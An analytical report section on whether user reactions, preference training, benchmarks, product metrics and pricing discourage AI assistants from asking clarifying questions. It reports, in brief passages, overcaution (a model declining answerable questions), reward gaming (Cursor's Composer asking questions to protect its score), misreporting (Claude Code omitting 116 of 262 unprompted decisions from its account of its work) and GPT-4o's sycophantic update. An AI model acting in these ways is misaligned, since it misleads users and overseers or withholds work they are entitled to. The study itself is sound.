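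Physical help is easier to check than an answer to an assistant's question. If someone presses the wrong button for a robot, the lift goes to the wrong floor, but a programmer's wrong answer about a branch may go unnoticed for a week. Even KnowNo's guarantee depends on people answering correctly. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of tasks. If people answered one question in ten wrongly, its success rate could fall to about 80%, below its 85% target.

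Clarifying questions can also affect how people judge the rest of an assistant's work. In the experiment on everyday decisions, people who answered two questions felt better understood but checked the reply less. We wouldn't expect visitors to feel better understood after a robot asks them to press a button.

A pilot study suggests that an attentive robot can have a similar effect. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a robot that either mostly waited for questions or offered encouragement and clarification when they seemed to struggle. People trusted the attentive robot more but weren't reliably more accurate with it. This is only weak evidence, because the groups weren't fully random and the robot gave help instead of requesting it.

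Even strong evidence about how people respond to robots that ask for help would be weak evidence about whether people want machines to defer to them. A person who presses a lift button for a robot decides whether to help it, but not where it goes or what it does there, so helping or ignoring the robot doesn't change how much control the person has over it.

### Repeated requests and the chance to walk away

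Most people meet a delivery robot only occasionally, but an agent can make dozens of requests a day to the same busy programmer. The virtual office results suggest that frequent requests to a busy person are particularly bad. In the virtual street, four participants also said they might stop helping the speaking robot if they met it often.

Repeated requests are also a problem in the assistant studies, but people react to them differently. Tired helpers ignore a robot, which leaves it stuck, while tired programmers approve an agent's command and let it continue. The robot researchers judged requests by how often people answered them, but that measure would not show that people had stopped reading an agent's requests.

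A passer-by can also ignore a robot's request and lose nothing. Nine participants in the virtual street liked the sad face and the game better partly because they felt free to ignore them. A user who ignores a coding agent's question may come back to an unfinished task. We should therefore expect users to ignore fewer requests than passers-by do but resent more of them, and to react by turning off the prompts or switching to another product. Many Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts, but there is little evidence about clarifying questions.

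Developers shouldn't copy the robots' solution directly. In the virtual office, Nanavati and colleagues' robot asks people who are likely to say yes and walks past the others. That works when there are many potential helpers, although the researchers worry that it could overburden the most helpful people, who may more often be women. A coding agent usually has only one user, so if it learned to leave an impatient user alone, it would stop asking even important questions, such as the one about the server.

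### What carries over

| Finding about robots | Does it apply to assistants? |
|---|---|
| Busy people help less, especially if the robot asks often | Probably, but tired users may approve carelessly instead of refusing |
| People mind requests that turn out to be unnecessary | Probably, since users also complain about questions on minor details |
| Asking when several actions are plausible raises success | Yes, if people answer correctly |
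| People like a robot more when it explains why it needs help | Possibly, but the assistant studies didn't compare questions with and without a reason |
| A sad robot seems less competent | Probably not for ordinary questions, since an assistant can ask without looking helpless |
| Strangers find a spoken request rude | Mostly not, since a user has already started the conversation |
| Asking for help doesn't reduce trust | Unknown, since the VADER study is too weak to establish this even for robots |

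The first two findings give some support to the premise that users penalise asking, but only when requests are frequent, badly timed or unnecessary. The robot studies don't show that people object to a machine just because it asks. None of the studies compared a robot and an assistant asking for the same thing, so the table's answers are inferences from separate experiments.

Researchers could compare robots and assistants directly in a virtual office like Nanavati and colleagues'. Participants would work on their own timed tasks while a machine delivered parcels for them. Half would have a robot that moved around the office, and the other half would have an assistant in a chat window that sent the parcels by courier.

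Either the robot or the assistant might stop to request a door code, which is a help request, or to ask which of two people called Sam should get a parcel, which is a clarifying question. Each request would take about ten seconds to answer. A comparison group would get a machine that never asks, and instead returns the parcel when it lacks the code and guesses which Sam should get it. Some parcels would belong to the participant and others to a colleague, to test whether people are less patient when the question protects somebody else's parcel.

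Participants would find out which parcels had not reached the right address, then decide whether to keep the machine for a second round or make the deliveries themselves. The researchers would also count participants' wrong answers, because people who keep the machine may still have stopped reading its questions.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 16% of people normally stop using the machine, and clarifying questions raise this to 24% for the assistant but have no effect for the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 720 people in each of four groups, or nearly 2,900 in total. Paying each person $5, as Nanavati and colleagues did in their first study, would cost about $14,500. A smaller experiment with a real robot could then test whether its physical presence matters, since closing a chat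 window is easier than ignoring a machine that is blocking the corridor.

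## How training and benchmarks score a question

Developers train assistants on signals such as a judge's choice between two replies or a score on a test, which are narrower than the opinions people give in experiments. The second premise is that users' dislike of questions affects these signals. But the signals can also penalize questions that every user would welcome, because the judge often has to choose before the question has led to a better reply.

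### One reply at a time

In the usual form of preference training, a judge reads a conversation and picks the best of several candidates for the assistant's next reply. If one candidate is a complete answer and another is a question, the judge can read the whole answer but can't see what the question would lead to.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for a command that deletes their old branches. Fifty of them mean local branches that they have already merged. Thirty mean local branches nobody has touched for a year, and twenty want merged branches deleted from the server as well. The chatbot could reply in several ways:

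| Reply | People satisfied at once | People satisfied one turn later |
|---|---|---|
| The command for merged local branches | 50 | 50 |
| "Which of these three do you mean?" | 0 | 100 |
| "Should this include the server?" | 0 | 70 |
| "Do you want a short or a long explanation?" | 0 | 50 |

The figures for the last two questions assume that the chatbot falls back on the most common reading for whatever it still doesn't know.

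If these people judge the command against the first question, the fifty whose reading it fits will pick the command. The other fifty get nothing useful from either reply, and if they choose at random, the command wins 75 of 100 comparisons, even though the question would eventually have helped everyone. The command might do even better with judges rating replies to someone else's request, because they can't tell when it is wrong for that person.

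Training can turn such a preference into something much stronger. One common method, direct preference optimisation, has a setting β that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If judges prefer the answer in a share *w* of comparisons, the model fits their choices best when its odds of answering instead of asking have grown by a factor of

(*w* / (1 − *w*))^(1/β)

With *w* at 75% and β at 1, a model that used to ask half of the time would ask a quarter of the time. With β at 0.1, a common value, it would ask about once in 59,000 requests. At that β, it would ask only 12% of the time even if judges preferred the answer just 55% of the time. Real training stops well before this limit but moves in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies other biases of this kind, also concludes that standard preference training magnifies small quirks in the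 data.

None of the judges in this example was annoyed by the question. The bias would therefore exist even if users didn't mind being asked, though impatient judges would increase it.

### Judging a question by what comes next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. They propose letting the conversation run for another turn before scoring the model's response. Simulated users with different readings answer the clarifying question, the model responds to each, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties.

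In the branch example, the question with three options would beat the command by 100 to 50. The question about the length of the explanation would tie with the command and lose the tie-break, which is the only allowance for the user's time. If 99 people out of 100 meant the same thing, a question would still win by 100 to 99, even though those 99 people would have answered it unnecessarily.

The method also allows a second turn after a clarifying question, but not to correct a wrong answer. If the chatbot gave everyone the command, the fifty people it doesn't suit could reply "no, I meant the ones nobody has touched". That would take 50 extra messages, compared with 100 if the chatbot asked everyone. The method therefore favours questions too much when mistakes are easy to see and fix. It makes more sense when people wouldn't notice the mistake, or when the command would already have deleted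 something.

The researchers tested the method with three small language models on questions people had typed into Google. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Base model | Answers at once | Always asks, no preference training | Always asks, trained on single-reply judgements | Always asks, trained on later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
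| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging questions by the later answers improved every model by 4 to 6 points over single-reply judgements, which shows that single-reply judgements are a poor way to pick the best question. But the judges in these two columns only compared questions with other questions, so the results don't test whether single-reply judgements make a model ask less, which the second premise depends on.

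Some of the gain may also come from the simulated users, who knew the answer, unlike a real person asking the question. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but other replies could still hint at it. Asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one reading, where there was nothing to clarify.

Learning when to ask was harder than learning what to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask or answer asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3. It scored 23.4 when the researchers had it ask equally often but at random.

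### What early models did

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often models check that they have understood someone. They took 300 conversations in which one person was comforting, teaching or trying to persuade another. For each message from the comforter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the message instead. They counted three ways of seeking common ground: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

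On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these. In the emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in only 3% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. So even skilled human helpers rarely ask for clarification in this narrow sense, and a model that did so in every message would be much further from human behaviour than one that never did.

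Shaikh and colleagues conclude from further experiments that preference training reduces these behaviours, but one of their comparisons, between two versions of the open model Mistral, is less clear. After preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, well within the margin of error. So the evidence that preference training discouraged follow-up questions is stronger than the evidence that it discouraged clarifying questions, and all of it comes from models that are now obsolete.

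When the researchers instead prompted GPT-3.5 to seek common ground, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, well above the human rate.

### Rewarding good questions

Developers don't have to let the judges' habits determine how often a model asks questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small model for questions that helped it write a better answer. A second model played a user with an invented life story, such as a small bistro owner who enjoys art and music. GPT-4 had access to the life story and wrote an ideal answer to the user's request.

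For each pairing of a user and a request, the small model held ten conversations, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers kept the one conversation of the ten that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds, a judge preferred the model's answers to the original model's 72% of the time.

A model trained only on its questions tends to lose the ability to answer and keeps asking. To prevent this, Andukuri and colleagues also trained their model on a final answer to each conversation. Their reward had no term for the user's effort, so three questions about a pasta recipe scored higher than one if they made the ideal answer even slightly more probable.

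Newer methods score the decision to ask separately from the question itself. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng reward a model for asking when a request is ambiguous and for answering when it isn't, and reward it further if the user's reply makes the right answer more probable. They found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. A model trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked about 86% of vague requests and chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking were noticeably worse at choosing.

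### How often current models ask

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,020 ambiguous requests. At each turn the model had to decide whether to ask or answer. Six types of simulated user replied to its questions. One type gave exactly the missing detail, and another refused to clarify and sometimes urged the model to proceed. The other four gave vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong replies, so the model was supposed to ask again.

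The table shows how often five of the models made the right choice.

| Model | Asks about the ambiguous request | Asks again after an unhelpful reply | Answers after a precise reply | Answers after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 81% | 69% | 41% |
| o3 | 72% | 68% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 49% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 87% | 45% | 97% | 73% |

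Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little, but their results don't support this for most of the models. Once the user had replied, eight of the ten models were more accurate in cases that called for another question than in cases that called for an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept asking almost two thirds of the time after the user had told it exactly what it needed.

The researchers also report that models do worse as conversations get longer, but this seems to result from how they counted. In their breakdown by turn, o3 scores 71.8% on the first turn and 46.1% on the second. Its accuracy on second-turn choices alone was 64.2%, and 71.8% of 64.2% is 46.1%. The other models fit the same pattern, so the score for each later turn is probably the share of conversations in which every choice so far was right. That share falls with each turn even if the model gets no worse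 at choosing.

Because the test presents asking as one of two options, it may also lead models to ask more often than they would in an ordinary chat. And answering isn't always the right choice when a user refuses to clarify. If a programmer tells the coding agent to stop asking and just clean up the branches, it might still be right for the agent to check before deleting anything from the server, but it would lose points for that on this test.

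Newer models still skip many questions when they write code. In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions that the benchmark's creators considered necessary, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. Models in 2026 may therefore ask chat users too many questions and programmers too few, although the evidence for chat and coding comes from different models and different tests.

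### Tests with nobody to ask

Many benchmarks can't reward a question because nobody is there to answer it. In a typical coding test, the agent gets a bug report and changes the code, and then hidden checks score the result. Suppose the report could mean two things and the agent's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.6 on average, while stopping to ask scores zero, the same as doing nothing.

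Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guesses persist partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

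If a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 60 by answering "I don't know" to the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it scores 68 on average and makes 32 false claims. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would lower the average score with guessing to 36, and a guess would be expected to raise the score only if the model's confidence was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh the many that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which tests agents on real bug reports.

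The argument applies only partly to clarifying questions. "I don't know" ends the attempt, while a question can still lead to a right answer, so a test with nobody to ask is even less fair to questions than to admissions of ignorance. But if a benchmark's tasks are fully specified, an agent loses no points by never asking, and rewarding it does no harm. Harm arises if developers train toward such scores and the agent also stops asking when requests are incomplete.

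A small experiment shows that scoring can change behaviour in this way. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them. With the penalty, it answered more of them correctly and still did well on the unanswerable ones. The experiment did not measure how much benchmark scoring has affected the assistants people use.

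### Tests with a simulated client

Some newer tests supply a simulated user to answer questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent gets an incomplete request and can ask unlimited questions of a model that plays the client and has the full requirements. The agent then writes the software, which has to pass every check.

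Two models took the test under three conditions:

| Tasks passed | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

A developer who trained on this test would have a strong reason to make the agent ask questions. But the size of the gain is partly due to the test's design. The checks rely on a specific start command and output format, which the agent often has to learn from the client. A real client might accept software that worked but used a different command.

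Agents stopped asking early even with a client who never tired of questions, so the client's impatience can't have been the cause. On average, the nine models had fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they ended the conversation. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks. The models may have learned in training to stop early, or they may not have realised what they were missing.

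Li and colleagues also compared asking questions before coding with asking them at any point. The agents did much worse when they could mix asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The agents also gave worse answers afterwards about what the client wanted. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. Another possibility is that the agents asked fewer questions once they were free to start coding.

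Either explanation is a reason for agents to ask early. But the researchers tested only two of the weaker models this way. Some questions also come up only after the work has begun, such as when an agent finds an unfamiliar branch on the server.

### Asking only what changes the program

Fang and colleagues wanted an agent to ask more necessary questions without asking many needless ones. Their method, CONTRA, has a model list possible questions about a programming request, with two plausible answers to each. It drops any question that is irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on the same inputs.

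A question is kept if, on at least one input, the two groups give different results and at least two of the three programs in each group agree. This reduces the chance that a bug in one program looks like a real difference. The agent then picks one of the remaining questions at a time, taking earlier replies into account, and stops after five questions or when none left are worth asking.

The researchers compared CONTRA with three other approaches. In one, the model decides for itself whether to ask. In another, Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume, a second agent reviews what the first is about to do and requests clarification if needed. The third, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request and asks questions if they behave differently. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

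| Method | Necessary questions that it asked | Its questions that were necessary | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 15% | 59% | 62.5% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 20% | 34% | 63.7% |
| ClarifyGPT | 29% | 20% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 37% | 50% | 64.6% |

CONTRA asked more than twice as many of the necessary questions as the unaided model, and half of its questions were useful. But only about two more programs in 100 passed the checks, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 probably guessed most of the missing details correctly, or the checks didn't depend on them. A model can therefore miss most of the questions on a benchmark's list without doing its users much harm.

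CONTRA comes close to selective clarification, but it doesn't account for how much a difference in the program's behaviour matters. A question about whether to show branch names in bold would pass the test with the six programs, and so would one about whether to keep the server copies, because both answers change the output. The choice between them would depend on the model's judgement.

The researchers also made a version for Claude Code that runs after the coding is done. It lists the decisions the agent made without instructions, along with the alternatives. In 40 small tasks, it found 262 such decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's account of its work. Such a list doesn't interrupt the developer, and for unreleased code it could replace many questions if the developer reads it.

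### Users who never lose patience

Simulated users are usually more cooperative than real ones. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a single request for clarification reveals the user's entire goal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the user knows exactly what they meant and answers each question in a sentence, or calls it irrelevant if the background information doesn't cover it. The simulated client in SWE-Clar had a supervisor who checked its replies before they were sent, which real clients don't have. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those went from wrong to right.

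These tests have the opposite bias from tests where the agent has nobody to ask. They count a question as no burden and provide more reliable answers than the agent would get in real life. An agent trained on them could learn to ask about anything that might matter.

How much this distorts the results depends on how much the questions help. If CONTRA's extra questions made one user in twenty give up, its success rate with GPT-5.5 would fall from 64.6% to 61.4%, below that of the model that decided for itself. In SWE-Clar, even if half the clients gave up, GPT-5.6 Luna would complete about 25% of the jobs, compared with 6% if it asked nothing.

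Some tests do count the burden that questions place on users. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) deducts points for each extra turn. One model, K2-Think V2, usually worked out what the user meant but asked so many questions that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, a much older model, came close to the best possible score. The ranking depends on the size of the deduction, which a developer could set using records of how often real users give up after a question.

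We don't know how much weight the large AI companies give these tests when they train their models. The published experiments show that judging single replies and testing without a user can lower the scores of clarifying questions, and that developers have several ways to correct this.

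## What product metrics and pricing reward

Companies also judge an assistant by whether people finish tasks with it, come back the next week or pay for it. If users dislike clarifying questions, developers could see that dislike in these metrics even when no judge compares two replies. But the metrics can also show the harm from wrong guesses, if the company waits long enough to see it.

### How a question moves each metric

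| Metric | When the agent asks | If the question prevents a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Falls if the user leaves without answering | Rises only if the company counts wrong results as failures |
| Time to result | Rises by the wait for a reply | Falls if the clock runs until the result is right |
| Interventions per session | Rises if answering counts as an intervention | Falls, because the user has less to correct |
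| Retention | Falls if impatient users don't return | Rises if the mistake would have driven users away |
| User ratings | Could go either way | Rise only if the user would have noticed the mistake before rating |
| Customer-service conversations closed without a human | Falls if the customer leaves at the question | Rises if the customer would otherwise have asked for a person |

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Neither measure penalizes a useful question. However, usage records may look much the same whether a programmer leaves with the right command for deleting branches or the wrong one.

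In the same post, OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to respond to someone who asks whether to break up with their boyfriend by asking questions and helping them weigh the decision, instead of giving an answer. A simple count of completed tasks would wrongly record that conversation as a failure if the user wanted a verdict. OpenAI chose this behaviour anyway, so it doesn't seem to treat every unanswered request as a failure.

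Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It concludes that staff were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results. Interventions could also fall because an agent stopped asking and nobody noticed its wrong guesses. The doubled success rate makes that unlikely here, at least for the hardest tasks, but a company that tracked only interventions couldn't rule it out.

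User ratings are a poor guide to mild annoyance. GrowthBook's *How to A/B Test AI* warns that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come mostly from people with strong opinions. Someone slightly irritated by a question may not rate it. The article also cites Kelli Hill of Khan Academy, an education organisation, who found that these ratings track how engaged people are more closely than how good the product is. Abandonment is easier to measure, but a rise in it doesn't show whether the people who stayed got better results.

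### An invented experiment with 1,000 tasks

Suppose a company tests two versions of an agent, one that guesses what users mean and one that asks them. Each version gets 1,000 tasks, with a different user for every task. The guessing version completes all 1,000 but gets 120 wrong. Thirty users leave when the other version asks a question. That version completes the remaining 970 tasks and gets 50 wrong.

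If the company counts completed tasks, guessing wins by 1,000 to 970. If it counts correct results, asking wins by 920 to 880.

A company that wants to count correct results can subtract only the mistakes it knows about. Let *d* be the share of mistakes detected before the experiment ends. The company then sees 1,000 − 120*d* apparent successes from guessing and 970 − 50*d* from asking, so guessing looks better whenever *d* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

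To see how this depends on time, suppose that people discover half of the remaining mistakes every two weeks:

| When the company counts | Apparent successes, guessing | Apparent successes, asking |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 1,000 | 970 |
| After one week | 965 | 955 |
| After two weeks | 940 | 945 |
| After four weeks | 910 | 933 |
| After all mistakes have surfaced | 880 | 920 |

The asking version overtakes the guessing version after about 11 days, but the differences after one, two and four weeks are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A company that ended its test at any of those points would find no clear winner and might choose the faster version, probably the one that guesses.

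Retention gives a similar result. Suppose the 30 people who left at the question never return, and some of those who got a wrong result from either version also leave for good once they discover it. The guessing version loses more users only if more than 43% of the people with wrong results leave. If a quarter of them leave, the guessing version loses 30 users and the asking version loses about 43. A company could keep more users by guessing, even though asking gave more people what they wanted.

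The experiment also assumes that people notice the same share of mistakes in both versions. The earlier experiment on everyday decisions suggests that they may check less after answering questions. If so, they would miss a larger share of the mistakes in the version that asks questions, and the company would overestimate how well that version did. Metrics can therefore overstate the value of asking questions as well as understate it.

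### When a metric rewarded too many questions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from people using it, and can release an improved version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, compared versions of the model and found that with the new training, its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the model took 10.3% less time.

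Counting the edits that users keep is a sensible way to detect wrong guesses, since programmers tend to remove code they didn't want. But Cursor's Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed this and changed the reward.

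Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula, but a simple one could cause the same problem. Suppose the model earns 1 point for an edit that lasts, loses 1 point for an edit that the user removes, and gets nothing for a question. If an edit has a 40% chance of lasting, editing loses an average of 0.2 points, while asking loses none. Asking therefore scores better, even if the user can't tell the model anything useful.

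Cursor's Composer is a counterexample to the idea that product signals always discourage questions. The model asked questions because they protected its score, which doesn't show that users liked them. Cursor says it still wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous.

Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, too soon to learn about a mistake that surfaces the following week. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make it easier to reward models in training for asking questions that prevent mistakes.

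### Paying for each resolved case

In customer service, the definition of success can also determine how much a business pays. The software company Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation resolved by Fin, an AI agent that answers their customers' questions. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Under Intercom's *Fin pricing* for businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence after an answer counts as a resolution.

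Intercom charges nothing if a customer never replies to Fin's clarifying question, even a good one, because Fin's last message wasn't an answer. But it earns 99 cents when a customer silently gives up on a bad answer. Sher confirms that Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

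Suppose 100 customers of a shop write that something is wrong with their order. Fin can guess what they mean or ask first, with these invented results:

| | Answers at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the right answer | 60 | 65 |
| Customer leaves silently after a bad answer | 15 | 5 |
| Customer leaves at the question | 0 | 20 |
| Customer asks for a person | 25 | 10 |
| Intercom charges | $74.25 | $69.30 |

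Fin helps five more customers by asking first, but Intercom earns about $5 less. If only 10 customers left at the question and the other 10 got the right answer, Intercom would earn $79.20, more than it does from guessing. Pricing per resolution therefore doesn't always favour guessing, but Intercom loses the fee for every customer who leaves at a question.

Intercom reduces this problem by cancelling the charge if a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help. In the first version of the example, if everyone who got a bad answer came back, Intercom would charge for 60 conversations when the assistant guesses and 65 when it asks, which matches the number of customers helped. The rule doesn't apply when a customer phones the shop instead or gives up.

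The pricing also affects deference more directly, because Intercom charges for only some of the conversations that Fin hands to a person. It doesn't charge when the customer asks for a person or when Fin follows the business's general rules for passing on difficult cases. It charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business wrote to end in a handover. Intercom therefore has no reason to discourage handovers written into a procedure, but it earns nothing from most others.

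A business can have Intercom's Fin collect information from customers who ask for a person. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. So a question that delays a customer's access to a human can earn Intercom money even if the customer never answers.

### Paying for use

A company can instead charge for each conversation, message or token (a small piece of text that a model processes). If it charges per conversation, it earns the same whether the assistant asks or guesses. If it charges per message or token, each question adds a little revenue, but a wrong guess may add more, because the customer also pays for the messages needed to fix it. This pricing gives a developer less reason to cut questions, but also little reason to prevent mistakes until customers start to leave.

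A flat subscription gives the opposite incentive. The company pays for the computing, so it saves money whenever a short question prevents an hour of wasted work.

HubSpot, which sells sales and support software, is among the companies changing how they charge. statichum.studio quotes HubSpot's April 2026 announcement that the price of its Customer Agent would go from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. HubSpot used to earn a dollar even if the customer left when the agent asked a question, and under the new pricing it would presumably earn nothing. The page also says that HubSpot had no public definition of a resolved conversation, so we can't tell whether it treats silence after an answer the way Intercom does.

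Prices can also affect permission requests. Claude Code's automatic approval uses a few extra tokens to check each action. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for these tokens on several plans, which removed a small financial reason for users to approve actions by hand.

### What Intercom says about asking

A company might gain from these incentives in the short term, but the businesses that buy Fin can object if it guesses badly. In *Improving Fin AI responses to vague queries*, a post on Intercom's forum, Gardner (2024) complained that Fin answered vague messages with correct but often irrelevant information. He wanted it to ask clarifying questions first. Gardner is only one customer, but his post shows that customers can also ask developers for more questions.

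Intercom has also announced that Fin asks for clarification when a customer's message is vague, instead of guessing. Intercom says this has raised resolution rates by up to 17 percentage points for some of the businesses that use Fin. If that is right, Intercom earns more when Fin asks. But Intercom doesn't give an average or explain how it made the comparison, and its definition of a resolution includes people who leave after an unhelpful answer.

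Intercom's *Fin, the breakthrough AI agent for customer service, keeps getting better* reports an average rise of 10 percentage points among businesses that tested new features. However, it links the rise to answers that combine several sources, a feature Intercom announced alongside clarifying questions, so we can't tell how much the questions contributed.

That announcement also says that Fin now asks questions where it used to pass vague requests to the support team. Customers may be glad to get an answer without waiting for a person. Fin defers less as a result of this change, but anyone who measured that by counting its questions would conclude that deference had increased.

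### Does automatic approval raise output by 25%?

The most prominent commercial claim about coding agents concerns permission requests. Anthropic says that users on its Team and Enterprise plans who have these requests approved automatically ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If fewer interruptions caused this increase, companies would have a strong financial reason to remove them.

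The figure doesn't isolate that effect. Automatic approval wasn't yet the default on these plans, so people who used it had chosen it or worked for a company that had, and they may already have been shipping more code. Suppose heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If half of the people with automatic approval are heavy users, that group averages 7.5. If a fifth of the people without it are heavy users, their group averages 6. The first group ships 25% more even though automatic approval has no effect.

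Anthropic doesn't give a sample size or time period, or say whether it compared different people or the same people before and after they switched. Pull requests are also a crude measure of output. A bad change and its later fix can count as two pull requests, so an agent that made more mistakes could appear more productive.

Fewer stops may still increase output. An agent that has to wait for approval can't work overnight, and Anthropic reports that Nuro, one of its business customers, uses automatic approval to run research agents that return finished work by morning. But testing whether output increases would require an experiment that assigns the approval setting at random and counts the changes still in use some weeks later.

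Even a real 25% gain would be weak evidence about clarifying questions, because automatic approval replaces most permission requests with a software check, and Claude can still ask what the user wants. People at Nuro and Adobe still review the finished pull requests and decide whether the code goes into the product. But they no longer approve each command, and some commands cause damage before anyone reviews the code.

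Annoyance can influence what a company buys. Gusto, another customer, adopted automatic approval because its engineers were so tired of permission requests that they were starting to switch off the checks entirely. The realistic alternative may have been no checks at all, in which case automatic approval improved safety.

### When user signals outweighed testers' doubts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how favourable user signals led the company to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in late April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

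Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. These results seemed good, as did those from OpenAI's automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

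OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's account shows that a large developer has trained on users' immediate reactions and let those reactions override its testers' judgment. The account is about flattery and doesn't mention clarifying questions, but if users react badly to questions in the moment, the same process could train models to ask fewer.

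But flattery is easier to notice than a missing question. Users can see it in the reply itself, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. If an update made ChatGPT ask fewer useful questions, users would see only confident answers, some of them wrong, and might not realise that a question was missing, so the change could last much longer.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to stop a release, even when tests with users looked good. That would weaken the influence of short-term signals, as long as somebody checks whether the model still asks clarifying questions when it should.

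### Would users leave a chatbot that admits doubt?

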